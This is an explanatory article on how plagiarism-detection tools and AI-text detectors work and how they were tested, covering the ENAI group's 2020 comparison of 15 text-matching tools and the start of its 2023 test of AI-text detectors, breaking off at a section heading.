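# Testing AI-Text Detectors with the Methods Used to Test Plagiarism Software

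## How text-matching tools and AI-text detectors work

Text-matching tools and AI-text detectors both check where a piece of writing came from. A text-matching tool, which most people know as plagiarism-detection software, compares a document with a collection of sources and marks the passages that are the same or similar. An AI-text detector estimates from the text alone whether it was produced by a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another. Universities, journals and conferences use these tools, sometimes within a single product. The vendor Turnitin, for example, puts a similarity score and an AI percentage in the same report but calculates them independently.

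### Text matching, step by step

Text matching is older than AI-text detection, and its design has largely settled. Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp (2019), in *Academic Plagiarism Detection*, reviewed 239 research papers on the subject and found that most methods that compare a document with outside sources first run a quick search for likely sources, then a slow comparison with each of them.

Before either stage, the tool extracts the plain text from the PDF or Word file, usually converts it to lowercase and removes punctuation, and cuts it into short overlapping sequences of words, known as n-grams. With sequences of five words, "the committee met again on Tuesday morning" yields three: "the committee met again on", "committee met again on Tuesday" and "met again on Tuesday morning". Together the sequences form a fingerprint of the document. Many tools turn them into numbers because computers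 compare numbers faster than strings of letters. Two different phrases occasionally get the same number, but this does little harm in a first search.

The first search exists because full comparison takes too much computation. *STEREO* (2021), a study of text reuse in scientific publications, explains that checking a collection of N documents against itself takes N × (N − 1) comparisons, or about a trillion for a million papers. Checking even a single essay this way is too much work if the collection is a large part of the web. So the tool looks up the essay's word sequences in an index, or sends some of them to a search engine, and keeps only the documents that seem to share text with the essay. When Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) examined 15 text-matching tools in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Turnitin ran its own web crawler, while Copyscape relied on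 Google and PlagScan on Microsoft's Bing. Search engines typically charge for queries, so a tool that depends on one has a reason to send few. The second stage compares the essay only with the documents found in the first, so it can't recover a source that the first stage missed.

The detailed comparison then proceeds in three steps:

1. Seeding: the tool finds a short stretch that occurs in both the essay and the candidate source.
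2. Extension: it lengthens the stretch in both directions, and joins neighbouring stretches if the gap between them is small enough. A copied paragraph in which the student changed four words can come out as one match rather than five.
3. Filtering: it throws out matches that are too short to mean anything and sorts out those that overlap.

What the user gets is a report with the matching passages highlighted, links to the sources, and usually a similarity percentage. The percentage is the number of matched words divided by the number of words in the document, so an essay of 2,000 words with 300 matched words scores 15%. (Turnitin describes the division upside down in its guide for students, but only this way round gives a percentage between 0 and 100.)

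### Why a match is not yet plagiarism

In their 2019 review, Foltýnek and colleagues define plagiarism as the use of ideas, content or structures without appropriate acknowledgement of the source, in a setting where people expect originality. A match shows only that the same words occur in two places, not whether the writer acknowledged the source or whether the words needed one. Turnitin calls its percentage "a Similarity score, not a plagiarism score" in its help pages, because correctly cited quotations, bibliographies and common phrases also match.

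Software can take over a little of this judgement. *Hamtajoo* (2021), which presents a checker for Persian academic manuscripts, describes a generic process whose last step checks whether matching passages have proper quotation marks. But quotation styles vary between languages, and some writers indent quotations instead of using marks. Other cases can't be judged from the two texts alone. If a student submits several drafts to the same repository, the final one can score 100%. Turnitin also gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's paper and submits it first, so that the classmate who wrote it gets the 100% score.

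A low percentage is no more conclusive than a high one, because the source may be missing from the index, or the writer may have paraphrased or translated it so thoroughly that few word sequences survive. If the student paid somebody to write a new essay, there is no source to find. The 2019 review describes ghostwriting as the only form of plagiarism that cannot be detected by comparison with a likely source. Similarly, new text from a language model may share no long passage with any existing document, so vendors had to build a different kind of tool to detect it.

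### Predictability and trained classifiers

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, sort current detectors into two broad categories. Detectors in the first category measure statistical properties of the text, chiefly how predictable its words are to a language model. Those in the second are classifiers, which are programs trained on examples of human and AI text.

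AI-text detectors can measure how predictable a document's words are. Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "the cat sat on the", it gives "mat" a high probability and "parliament" a tiny one. A detector can run a finished document through a model and record the probability of each word. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, calculated by averaging their logarithms, reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10; at one in fifty, it is 50. Language models tend to pick probable words, so low perplexity counts as evidence of machine writing.

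The simplest detectors compare the average log probability with a fixed cut-off. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, objected that the average ignores what the probabilities look like around the passage. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the passage, with a second model filling in short gaps, and computes:

discrepancy = log probability of the original − average log probability of the altered copies

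DetectGPT relies on the idea that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change makes it less probable. Changes to a human passage may make it more or less probable, so the average difference in log probability between the original and its rewritten versions stays closer to zero. Fast-DetectGPT, a later method, avoids the rewriting, which takes a lot of computation, and compares the words in the text with alternatives that a model might have chosen.

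Binoculars, another widely used method, uses two related language models. *SPADE* (2026) explains that it divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other on the same text. Cross-perplexity provides a baseline, since some subjects produce improbable words whoever writes about them. A lower ratio indicates machine writing, but *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of disaster posts on social media, reverses the sign so that a higher score indicates AI, as it already does with raw log probability. Anyone who collects scores from several detectors therefore has to check whether higher scores indicate AI or human writing in each one.

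The weakness of all these methods is that people also write predictable prose. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) mentions people who write in a second language and keep to familiar constructions, and technical fields that use standard wording. Such texts do have low perplexity, but machine generation is only one possible cause of it.

The developer of a classifier trains a neural network to tell human texts from AI texts using examples of both, rather than choosing a measure in advance. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts, which should help the network learn differences in writing rather than topic. Users cannot see which features the network uses, and vendors publish few details. In practice, classifiers overlap with detectors based on a chosen measure. Turnitin, for example, trains its classifiers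 on human and AI writing, and says they pick up differences in word probability.

A classifier's ability to recognise AI text depends on its training examples. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that trained detectors tend to fit the topics they have seen and need retraining when a new language model appears. Turnitin accordingly publishes a list of the model versions its detector covers. Researchers also try a third approach, prompting a general-purpose language model to classify the text. *CrisisFake* calculates the score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "AI" and "HUMAN".

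### From score to label

All these methods first produce a score. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged.

Turnitin's English detector shows how one figure can depend on many such choices without revealing them. The model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. It labels sentences above a threshold "AI" and the rest "Human". The document's percentage is the share of sentences labelled "AI", not the probability that the student used AI. The calculation leaves out headings, lists, references and anything else that the software does not treat as prose. Below 20%, the report shows an asterisk instead of a number. For an essay with 40 sentences of prose, the teacher sees 30% if 12 sentences cross the threshold, but only an asterisk if 6 do.

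Saha and colleagues set the threshold for three freely available detectors by running them on peer reviews known to be written by people and choosing a value at which none of those reviews was flagged. For GPTZero, they needed no explicit threshold because they used whichever of the classes "AI", "mixed" and "human" had the highest probability. This decision rule can label a text "AI" at a probability of only 40% if the other two classes get 35% and 25%.

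### Four outcomes and three rates

Once a detector has labeled the test documents, each document has one of four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume a test with 100 AI-written and 900 human-written documents.

| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
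| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all human-written documents = 45 ÷ 900 = 5%
- False negative rate = false negatives ÷ all AI-written documents = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged documents = 80 ÷ 125 = 64%

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision because both seem to measure how often a detector is wrong. The false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are AI-generated, which is what a teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know. In this example, the detector flags only 5% of human-written documents, but more than a third of the documents it flags were written by people.

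Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose a higher threshold flags 60 of the AI-written documents and 9 of the human-written ones. The false positive rate drops to 1%, the false negative rate doubles to 40%, and precision rises to 87%. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as some human texts score higher than some AI texts.

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of AI-written documents among all those checked, which is 10% in the table. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of them along with 495 essays by people, so precision is about 16%. If half are AI-written, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 95%. A university given only a vendor's error rates therefore can't tell how far to trust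 a flag, because that also depends on what share of its own students' essays are AI-written.

To fill in such a table, the tester needs ground truth, which means knowing for certain how each document was written. The tester must also decide what counts as AI-written. An essay that a student drafted and a language model then corrected could go in either row, and the choice changes the rates.

### A source to open, or only a score

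When a text-matching tool marks a paragraph in an essay and names a web page as the source, the teacher can open the page, compare the two passages and decide what happened. The student can do the same, and so can an appeals committee whose members have never used the tool. In their 2020 test, Foltýnek and colleagues recommended that reports give the exact web address and the date on which the tool stored the page, so that anyone can repeat the comparison independently. Some matches lead to publishers' databases or other students' papers, which outsiders cannot open, but someone with access can still consult the document.

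If an AI-text detector gives the same paragraph a score of 0.93, there is no source document to open. The report highlights the sentences that crossed the threshold, and a second detector would add another score, quite possibly based on the same property of the text. As Schnell puts it, "We see the words, not the history that produced them." Drafts, notes or a conversation with the student may reveal more about that history, but someone has to look for them outside the report.

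Testers, like teachers, can check every match from a text-matching tool against its source, including matches that nobody planted, but they can judge a detector's flag only by what they knew about the document before uploading it.

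## The 2020 test of 15 text-matching tools

Foltýnek and colleagues planned their test in 2018 to find out how text-matching tools perform in everyday university use, especially in languages other than English. They were a group within the European Network for Academic Integrity (ENAI), had no outside funding and used free accounts from the vendors. Debora Weber-Wulff of HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, designed the method. She had tested such tools repeatedly between 2004 and 2013. In the 2010 round, the five best were 60 to 70% effective, according to HTW Berlin's *Presseinfo Nr. 3 2011* (2011). In her last round, she compared 15 tools on English, German and Hebrew documents and found serious problems with both missed copying and false alarms.

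Most other comparisons were of little use to a buyer. Many only listed features, often from the vendors' own websites. In 2016 Křížková, Tomášková and Gavalec ran eight articles through five tools and compared the percentages but, as Foltýnek and colleagues point out, did not report how much of each article was plagiarised. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a result of 40% is accurate. The ENAI group avoided this problem by making its own documents, so it knew where each passage came from.

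### Assumptions about students and teachers

The group began with ten assumptions about how universities use these tools, based on some members' teaching experience. It assumed that students mostly copy from the internet, especially Wikipedia, that some disguise what they copy, that very few use technical tricks, and that most combine several sources. It also assumed that teachers have many documents to check and little time to read reports, and that a university needs a printed report for the student's file if it punishes a student.

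Because of these assumptions, every language set included a Wikipedia article and a document assembled from five sources, and the usability criteria covered bulk uploads and downloadable reports. The group also expected universities to want the yearly price, but most vendors negotiate it with each customer and would not disclose it. The results are most useful to a university whose students copy in the way the group expected. Where students mainly copy from library books or from each other, a tool could do much worse than it did in this test.

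### From 63 vendors to 15 tools

Between June and September 2018 the group contacted 63 vendors, and 20 agreed to take part. The group excluded three tools that did not search online sources and one whose web form accepted only 150 words. One vendor withdrew after the group uploaded the documents. That left 15 tools. They ranged from Turnitin, with 15,000 institutional customers, to Dupli Checker, a free website that accepts 1,000 characters at a time.

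Fewer than a quarter of the vendors contacted appear in the results. A vendor that expects to do badly has a reason to decline, so the 15 tools tested may well be better than the market as a whole. Foltýnek and colleagues don't report why the other 43 did not take part.

### The documents in each language

The group prepared documents in Czech, English, German, Italian, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. Its members and their helpers followed written guidelines, so that each language had at least the same basic set:

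| Document | Where the text came from | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | One article in the language | Copied; synonyms replaced; paraphrased |
| Other single source | Four to five pages of any publicly available text | Copied; synonyms replaced; paraphrased |
| Translation | The English Wikipedia article on plagiarism detection | Half by Google Translate, half by a person |
| Multi-source | Five different texts | Copied; synonyms replaced; paraphrased |
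| Original | New text, not online and never submitted to a text-matching tool | One |

If each version counts as a document, there are 11 per language. (In one place Foltýnek and colleagues describe a single document divided into thirds, but their results count three documents for each Wikipedia article.) The people who prepared the texts did the synonym replacement and paraphrasing by hand. Replacing words with synonyms keeps the sentence structure, as when "the council postponed the vote" becomes "the council delayed the vote", while paraphrasing can change the structure too.

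To build each multi-source document, the group took paragraphs of about 100 words from five texts, labelled A to E, and arranged them in the order ABCDE five times, for a total of 25 paragraphs and about 2,500 words. Neighbouring paragraphs always come from different sources, so one long match isn't enough to identify them all. The pattern imitates the work of a student who pastes together passages from several websites. Foltýnek and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't imitate the mixing of sources within a paragraph.

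Some languages had extra documents. Many Slovak students attend Czech universities, so the Czech set included a translation from Slovak and the Slovak set one from Czech. The Latvian set included a translation from Russian because Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority. The group also tried three technical disguises in Czech: invisible white characters, lookalike letters from another alphabet, and text saved as an image. The article has no separate results for these.

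The group left out sources that only some tools could reach. Before the test, one vendor had complained that Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases gave it an unfair advantage, and the group agreed. Excluding these sources makes the comparison of the software fairer, but it also ignores a real benefit to Turnitin's customers. A university that is choosing a product, rather than ranking matching methods, might reasonably include such sources.

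### What the vendors knew

A vendor that knows the test documents can add their sources to its index. Foltýnek and colleagues published their protocol in 2019, while they were still uploading documents. In it, they promised not to tell vendors before testing how they had made the document set. They told vendors the test's aim and general criteria, and that it involved several languages. They uploaded the documents at times the vendors did not know.

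The testers left every tool on its default settings and recorded any visible values, such as the minimum number of consecutive matching words. Default settings show what a teacher gets without special knowledge, though a tool with a cautious default may do better once an administrator adjusts it. They uploaded PDFs if the tool accepted them and otherwise used Word or plain-text files. If a tool took no files, they pasted in the text.

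In the protocol, the researchers also planned to keep the time between submissions to different tools as short as possible, and they expected full results by spring 2019. The main round ran from November 2018 to May 2019, and a further round with multi-source documents followed from August to November 2019. The researchers had to fit the work around their jobs and made real progress only in semester breaks. The protocol also listed a ninth language, Greek, which does not appear in the results.

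### From a report to a score

The group ignored the tools' similarity percentages because they are a poor measure of how much of the text a student copied. The percentages can also vary widely between tools. In 2011 Weber-Wulff and Katrin Köhler uploaded the doctoral thesis of the German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg to five tools. Ephorus reported 5%, PlagScan 15.9%, Urkund 21% and iThenticate 40%, according to *Plagiarism Detection Software* (2020) on Weber-Wulff's blog, Copy-Shake-Paste. Volunteers who compared the thesis with its sources had found plagiarism on 94% of the pages.

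Instead, two or three members of the group read every report for a language and gave each document 0 to 5 points for how much of the known copying the tool had found:

- 5: all or almost all
- 4: a major portion
- 3: more than half
- 2: half or less
- 1: a very minor portion
- 0: one sentence or less

For original documents, the group reversed the scale, so that a tool lost points for marking text. If two raters' scores differed by no more than one point, the group averaged them. Otherwise they discussed the case. Some of the tools' reports were hard to score because they showed only the matches, not the rest of the document. The article doesn't state how often the raters agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell how much a difference of, say, 0.2 points between two tools means.

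If a document is copied in equal parts from five sources and a tool finds all the text from three of them, it has found 60% of the text and gets 3 points. If it finds the text from only one, it has found 20%, which one rater could call "a very minor portion" and another "half or less". Two tools can also have the same average score but give a teacher very different experiences. A tool that finds everything in half the documents and nothing in the rest averages 2.5, and so does one that finds about half the text in every document.

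### Coverage by language

Coverage was best in English and worst in Czech. For each language, the table gives the best tool and the average across the tools, calculated from the scores that Foltýnek and colleagues published.

| Language | Average of all tools | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | PlagScan, 4.0 |
| Italian | 2.4 | PlagiarismCheck.org, PlagScan and StrikePlagiarism.com, 3.7 each |
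| Spanish | 2.1 | Urkund, 3.4 |
| German | 2.0 | PlagAware, 3.3 |
| Latvian | 1.9 | PlagiarismCheck.org, 3.8 |
| Turkish | 1.5 | Urkund, 3.1 |
| Slovak | 1.5 | Urkund, 2.6 |
| Czech | 1.3 | StrikePlagiarism.com, 2.2 |

(The Italian average covers 14 tools because the group's account with Akademia, a tool from Kosovo, did not allow Italian.)

A tool's rank in English was a poor predictor of its rank in other languages. Turnitin came second in English with a score of 3.7 but twelfth in Latvian with 1.2, while PlagiarismCheck.org came tenth in English and first in Latvian. A Latvian university that relied on an English-only test might have bought a tool that performed poorly in Latvian.

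Part of the difference between languages may come from the group's choice of sources, because each set drew on only a handful. No tool found the Slovak paper, although it was in an open-access journal. Only Urkund found an open-access book in Turkish. Intihal.net, a Turkish product that by its own account serves 50 universities in the country, missed it. With so few sources, one missing document can lower a language's score for nearly every tool. The group also had no documents in Albanian or Slovenian, so it could not test Akademia and DPV, two tools built mainly for those markets, in the languages where they may work best.

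### Coverage by source

The tools did best with Wikipedia, averaging 2.1, followed by online articles at 1.7, open-access papers at 1.2 and student theses at 0.5. These averages cover both copied and disguised text.

The highest-scoring tool also varied by source. Urkund scored highest for Wikipedia (3.0), PlagiarismCheck.org for online articles (2.8), Turnitin for open-access papers (1.8) and StrikePlagiarism.com for student theses (2.1). The result for theses is shaky because StrikePlagiarism.com was the only tool to find a Czech thesis from 2010 that anyone could download from a university website. Foltýnek and colleagues suggest that its lead may reflect the language of that thesis.

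Even Wikipedia is difficult for these tools, because many other websites copy its articles and the articles keep changing. If a tool has an old version of an article and the copies elsewhere are newer, its report may list many small matches instead of one large one. A teacher in a hurry could mistake these for a few common phrases.

### Coverage by disguise

The scores fell steadily as the text was more heavily disguised. The next table covers all sources and adds each tool's coverage and usability categories.

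| Tool | Copied | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Translated | Coverage category | Usability category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akademia | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Marginally useful | Marginally useful |
| Copyscape | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | Marginally useful | Marginally useful |
| Docol©c | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Marginally useful | Useful |
| DPV | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Unsuited | Partially useful |
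| Dupli Checker | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Unsuited | Marginally useful |
| intihal.net | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Unsuited | Marginally useful |
| PlagAware | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Partially useful | Partially useful |
| PlagiarismCheck.org | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 | Marginally useful | Partially useful |
| Plagiarism Software | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Marginally useful | Marginally useful |
| PlagScan | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | Partially useful | Useful |
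| StrikePlagiarism.com | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | Partially useful | Partially useful |
| Turnitin | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | Partially useful | Useful |
| Unicheck | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | Marginally useful | Useful |
| Urkund | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Partially useful | Useful |
| Viper | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Marginally useful | Partially useful |

No tool scored above 3.2 for plain copying, which seems surprisingly low because finding identical text is what this software does best. On text copied from Wikipedia, however, Urkund scored 5.0, Turnitin and StrikePlagiarism.com 4.9, and Unicheck 4.8. The 15 tools averaged 3.9 on the Wikipedia text, compared with 2.4 on copied text from all sources. Copying is the same operation whatever the source, so most of the gap probably comes from sources that were missing from the tools' indexes.

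The Wikipedia texts show the effect of disguise most clearly, because nearly every tool can find the source. The average score on them fell from 3.9 for copied text to 2.9 for text with synonyms and 1.5 for paraphrases. With synonyms, Urkund, PlagiarismCheck.org and Turnitin still scored above 4, while Viper dropped from 4.6 to 2.4. PlagiarismCheck.org had the best score for paraphrases, 2.8, and Foltýnek and colleagues judged no tool satisfactory at detecting them.

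Almost all the tools failed to detect translated text. Most missed both the machine translation and the human one, so Foltýnek and colleagues dropped the comparison between them. The few matches were mostly in the reference lists, where titles and authors' names stay the same in translation. The group advises teachers that a report with hardly any matches except in the references may point to a translated source. Such a report may also mean only that two writers cited the same works, and some tools leave out references by default.

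Akademia was the exception, scoring 1.1 for translated text, though this is still close to "a very minor portion". It was the only tool that analysed meaning and let the user choose a language to translate into. Its small database limited its performance elsewhere.

### One source or five

Foltýnek and colleagues report that ten tools improved on multi-source documents and that only two, Akademia and Unicheck, declined sharply. This is true of the Wikipedia text, on which ten tools did better and five did worse. Over all sources, however, six did better, three stayed level and six did worse.

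| | Better with five sources | Level | Worse with five sources | Average, one source | Average, five sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| All sources | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The all-sources figures don't show that text-matching tools generally handle multi-source documents better. Individual tools' scores changed a lot, though. PlagAware rose from 2.3 to 3.3, while Copyscape, PlagiarismCheck.org and Unicheck each lost half a point.

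Foltýnek and colleagues' explanation is that a document with several sources gives a tool several chances to find one. If a document has only one source and the tool's index lacks it, the tool finds nothing. With five sources, it will probably find at least one. For example, if an index holds 60% of all possible sources, it has a 60% chance of holding a document's only source, but about a 99% chance of holding at least one of five.

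This is a good reason to expect fewer blank reports, but it does not explain higher scores, because the raters gave points for the amount of text found. On average, the same index holds three of the five sources and so covers 60% of the text, and it also covers 60% of the single-source documents. The equal averages over all sources are therefore to be expected.

Having several chances to find a source can't explain the improvement on Wikipedia text either, since each document has only one Wikipedia article to find. The tools may have changed between the main round and the later one with multi-source documents, or the Wikipedia articles in the later round may have been easier to find. The published results can't separate these possibilities from a real effect of shorter passages. To find out whether mixing sources matters, a tester should use the same source texts in single-source and multi-source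 documents and upload both kinds at the same time.

Individual tools' results varied greatly with the sources. According to HTW Berlin's *S19-05-PlagScan*, PlagScan found most of the copying in the English multi-source documents but none in the Slovak ones. HTW Berlin's *S19-04-PlagAware* reports that PlagAware scored very high on multi-source documents in every language, both for copied text and for text with words replaced by synonyms, but low on online articles in Czech, Slovak, Latvian and Turkish.

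### False alarms and original documents

Foltýnek and colleagues included one original document in each language set to check for false alarms, so most tools had eight chances to flag text that nobody had copied. They scored these documents on the reversed scale, but the article has no separate table for them, so readers can't look up how any one tool did on original text.

The closest substitute is a usability criterion, whether false positives spoil the report. Eleven of the 15 tools passed, and Akademia, intihal.net, Plagiarism Software and Unicheck failed. The judgement is yes or no, and the article does not define how many wrong matches spoil a report. A tool could pass and still raise false alarms, since Foltýnek and colleagues conclude that every tool does, for instance by counting correctly quoted passages as matches.

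Eight documents would be too few to measure a false-alarm rate anyway. A tool that wrongly marks a quarter of original documents would still have about a one in ten chance of marking none of the eight. A test of detectors needs far more human-written documents than the 2020 design provides, because a detector's false flag is harder to dismiss than a wrong match.

Including the original documents in the overall coverage score would raise the score of a tool that finds nothing, because the reversed scale gives such a tool full marks for an original document. Foltýnek and colleagues calculated the overall score as "an average of the scores for each testing document", which, taken literally, includes the originals.

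The language scores almost certainly leave out the original documents. DPV scored 0.0 in Czech, Italian, Latvian, Slovak and Spanish, yet it passed the false-alarm criterion. If the original document in each set of 11 had counted for 5 points, DPV would have scored about 0.5 in each of those languages.

The overall score probably also leaves out the results on original texts. PlagiarismCheck.org's eight language scores average 2.4, just below the 2.5 it needed for the second-highest category. It also passed the false-alarm criterion, and full marks on the originals would have raised its average to about 2.6, but Foltýnek and colleagues placed it in the category below. This evidence is indirect, and a new test can avoid the question by reporting coverage and false alarms separately.

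### Why the top category stayed empty

Under the 2019 protocol, the group was to use its expert judgement to sort the tools into four categories, from "useful" to "unsuited" for academic institutions. For the final article, the group instead divided the 0–5 scale into four equal parts. A tool needed at least 3.75 to count as useful, 2.5 as partially useful and 1.25 as marginally useful.

No tool reached 3.75. PlagAware, PlagScan, StrikePlagiarism.com, Turnitin and Urkund were partially useful. Seven others were marginally useful, and Dupli Checker, DPV and intihal.net were unsuited. The testers named the categories before seeing the results, which made it harder to adjust them in favour of a particular product. This was a sensible precaution because the group had some ties to vendors.

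However, the labels depend heavily on the mix of documents. Translations and paraphrases lowered every average, and the category boundaries divide the scale into quarters without regard to what a university needs. A university that cares only about text copied from Wikipedia could call several of these tools excellent on the same evidence. Foltýnek and colleagues warn that no single number can sum up the results, and the scores for each language, source and method of disguise are more useful to a buyer than the category.

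### Usability

The usability test had 23 criteria in three groups. Two team members checked every tool against each criterion and gave one point or none, then discussed their differences with a third member. They gave half a point if they still disagreed, or if the tool had a function that they could not find without detailed guidance.

| Group | Criteria | Weight | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of results | 9 | 3 | 27 |
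| Workflow | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Other aspects | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 23 | | 47 |

To meet all six workflow criteria, a tool had to accept several documents at once, not require details such as author and title, keep the original file names, set no word limit, use one language throughout and handle a document as long as a bachelor's thesis. Docol©c, DPV, PlagScan, Unicheck and Urkund did so. Bulk upload was the rarest of these features, although it is the one that teachers with a hundred essays to check need most.

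The group gave the most weight to how the tools presented results because unclear reports can mislead the people who decide a case. Members of a disciplinary committee may have no account with the tool and see only a printout. Thirteen tools produced downloadable reports, but only eight showed page numbers and five kept the document's formatting. Only Urkund's downloaded report showed the suspect passage and its source side by side. PlagScan and Urkund met eight of the nine criteria, while Copyscape met only the one on false positives.

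HTW Berlin's pages on the individual tools describe faults that would not show up in a list of features. Akademia was the only tool with any real success on translations, but according to HTW Berlin's *S19-08-Akademia*, the PDF report of its cross-language check was corrupted and would not open. Its other PDF reports cut off the list of sources at the bottom of the page. HTW Berlin also found that Latvian text in Plagiarism Software's downloaded reports was unreadable because question marks had replaced many of the letters.

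The remaining eight criteria covered clear prices, a free trial, connections to learning platforms (two criteria), telephone support, support in English, correct English and the absence of outside advertising. To test the support, Weber-Wulff herself called every vendor from a German university during office hours. PlagAware had only an answering machine. At Turnitin, the person who answered kept saying that all the information was on the website and referred her to the sales department. PlagiarismCheck.org and Unicheck were the only tools to meet all eight criteria.

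The cutoffs for the usability categories were 35, 23 and 11 points. Five tools were rated useful (Docol©c, PlagScan, Turnitin, Unicheck and Urkund), five partially useful, five marginally useful and none unsuited. PlagScan's points add up to 43 of 47.

The weights affected how the tools were rated. Docol©c and PlagiarismCheck.org each earned 18 of the 23 unweighted points. With the weights, Docol©c scored 36 and was rated useful, while PlagiarismCheck.org scored 33 and was rated partially useful. Foltýnek and colleagues described both the criteria and the weights as subjective, and published all the scores so that universities could apply their own weights.

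A high usability score also doesn't show that a tool works. DPV scored 32 of 47 points for usability, although it found almost none of the copied text. The group therefore plotted coverage and usability on separate axes rather than adding them together. A tester of AI-text detectors should likewise report false alarms separately, because they are worth only 3 of the 47 points in this scheme. A detector that often wrongly accused students could still score well for usability if its reports were easy to download and it offered telephone support in English.

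### After publication

Foltýnek and colleagues sent the vendors a draft of the results before publication and corrected what they could. Many vendors answered that their tools had improved since the test. The group kept the original scores, arguing that if they repeated any part of the test, they would have to repeat it for every tool.

Turnitin announced in June 2020 that it had bought Unicheck, and Urkund and PlagScan announced a merger in September. Copy-Shake-Paste noted that October that these were the four best tools in the test on coverage and usability combined. The group planned to repeat the test after three years, but by 2023 the group was testing 14 purported detectors of AI-generated text, according to ENAI.

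## How the same group tested AI-text detectors in 2023

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, developers released dozens of tools that they said could recognise its writing. The working group behind the 2020 test widened its remit from text-matching tools to technology and academic integrity in general, according to ENAI, and decided to test these detectors. *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca et al., 2023) reported the results. Four of its eight authors, including Weber-Wulff and Foltýnek, had also worked on the 2020 article.

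The group wanted to know whether detectors could reliably recognise human and ChatGPT writing, and how consistent the tools were with each other. They also asked how detection is affected when someone machine-translates a human text or edits a ChatGPT text to disguise it.

### The choice of tools

The group found 18 detectors through Google and social media and excluded six. Two were unavailable, two were browser extensions, one required payment and one gave no result that the group could score. The group added two commercial products to the remaining 12, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck.org, which had also been in the 2020 test. Turnitin, a sponsor of a conference that two of the group's members help to organise, offered access on its own initiative. The group then approached PlagiarismCheck.org so that Turnitin would not be the only paid system.

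The group could test free websites without a vendor's permission, unlike in 2020, so the sample includes some very weak tools. It also includes two research demonstrations, DetectGPT and the GPT-2 Output Detector, both built around GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. A university was unlikely to buy either, but both count as much as Turnitin in the averages.

### Fifty-four documents

Nine researchers, the eight authors and a colleague from the 2020 team, each prepared one document in each of six classes:

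| Class | How the researchers made it | Length in characters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Wrote an English text at undergraduate level in their own field | About 10,000 | Human |
| Machine-translated | Wrote a text in another language and translated it with DeepL or Google Translate | About 10,000 | Human |
| Unedited AI, set 1 | Generated a text with ChatGPT | At least 2,000 | AI |
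| Unedited AI, set 2 | Did the same with a different prompt | At least 2,000 | AI |
| Manually edited AI | Generated a text, then replaced words with synonyms or reordered parts of sentences | At least 2,000 | AI |
| Machine-paraphrased AI | Generated a text, then ran it through the paraphrasing tool Quillbot on its default settings | At least 2,000 | AI |

The human texts had never been online, and the researchers did not even send them as email attachments. Any text on the internet may have gone into a language model's training data, which could make it look more predictable. The researchers also wrote the texts themselves, so they were certain who the author was.

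In the 2020 test, a translated Wikipedia article counted as disguised copying that a good tool should find, whereas in 2023 a translated essay counted as a person's own work, which a good tool should not flag. Some universities may disagree with the 2023 classification, since a translation program chose the English words. A student who drafts in Latvian and submits the DeepL version has used AI, though not to produce the ideas or the argument.

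Side-by-side comparisons in the article's appendix show that some researchers heavily rewrote their ChatGPT text for the manually edited class, while others replaced only a few words. The result for this class therefore averages quite different amounts of editing.

### 756 runs

The group ran all 54 documents through all 14 tools. It tested the free tools between 7 and 28 March 2023, Turnitin in mid-April and PlagiarismCheck.org in early May. All the AI text came from the version of ChatGPT dated 13 February 2023. Some tools prompted users to rate the results, but the researchers gave no ratings to avoid supplying training data.

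Most free tools limited the length of a text. Compilatio accepted 2,000 characters, Writer 1,500 and DetectGPT 256 words, so the researchers removed whole sentences from the end of a document until it fitted. Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck.org received complete documents, and their vendors knew the documents were part of a test. For both reasons, Weber-Wulff and colleagues warn that these two tools' results may not be comparable with the rest. The human texts these two tools received were also up to five times as long as the AI texts, which would favour the human classes if detectors do better with more text.

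The group accidentally ran a few documents twice and got different results. The detector Check for AI rated one document as having a low risk of AI, then a high risk five days later. The researchers did not investigate this systematically.

### From a percentage to five labels

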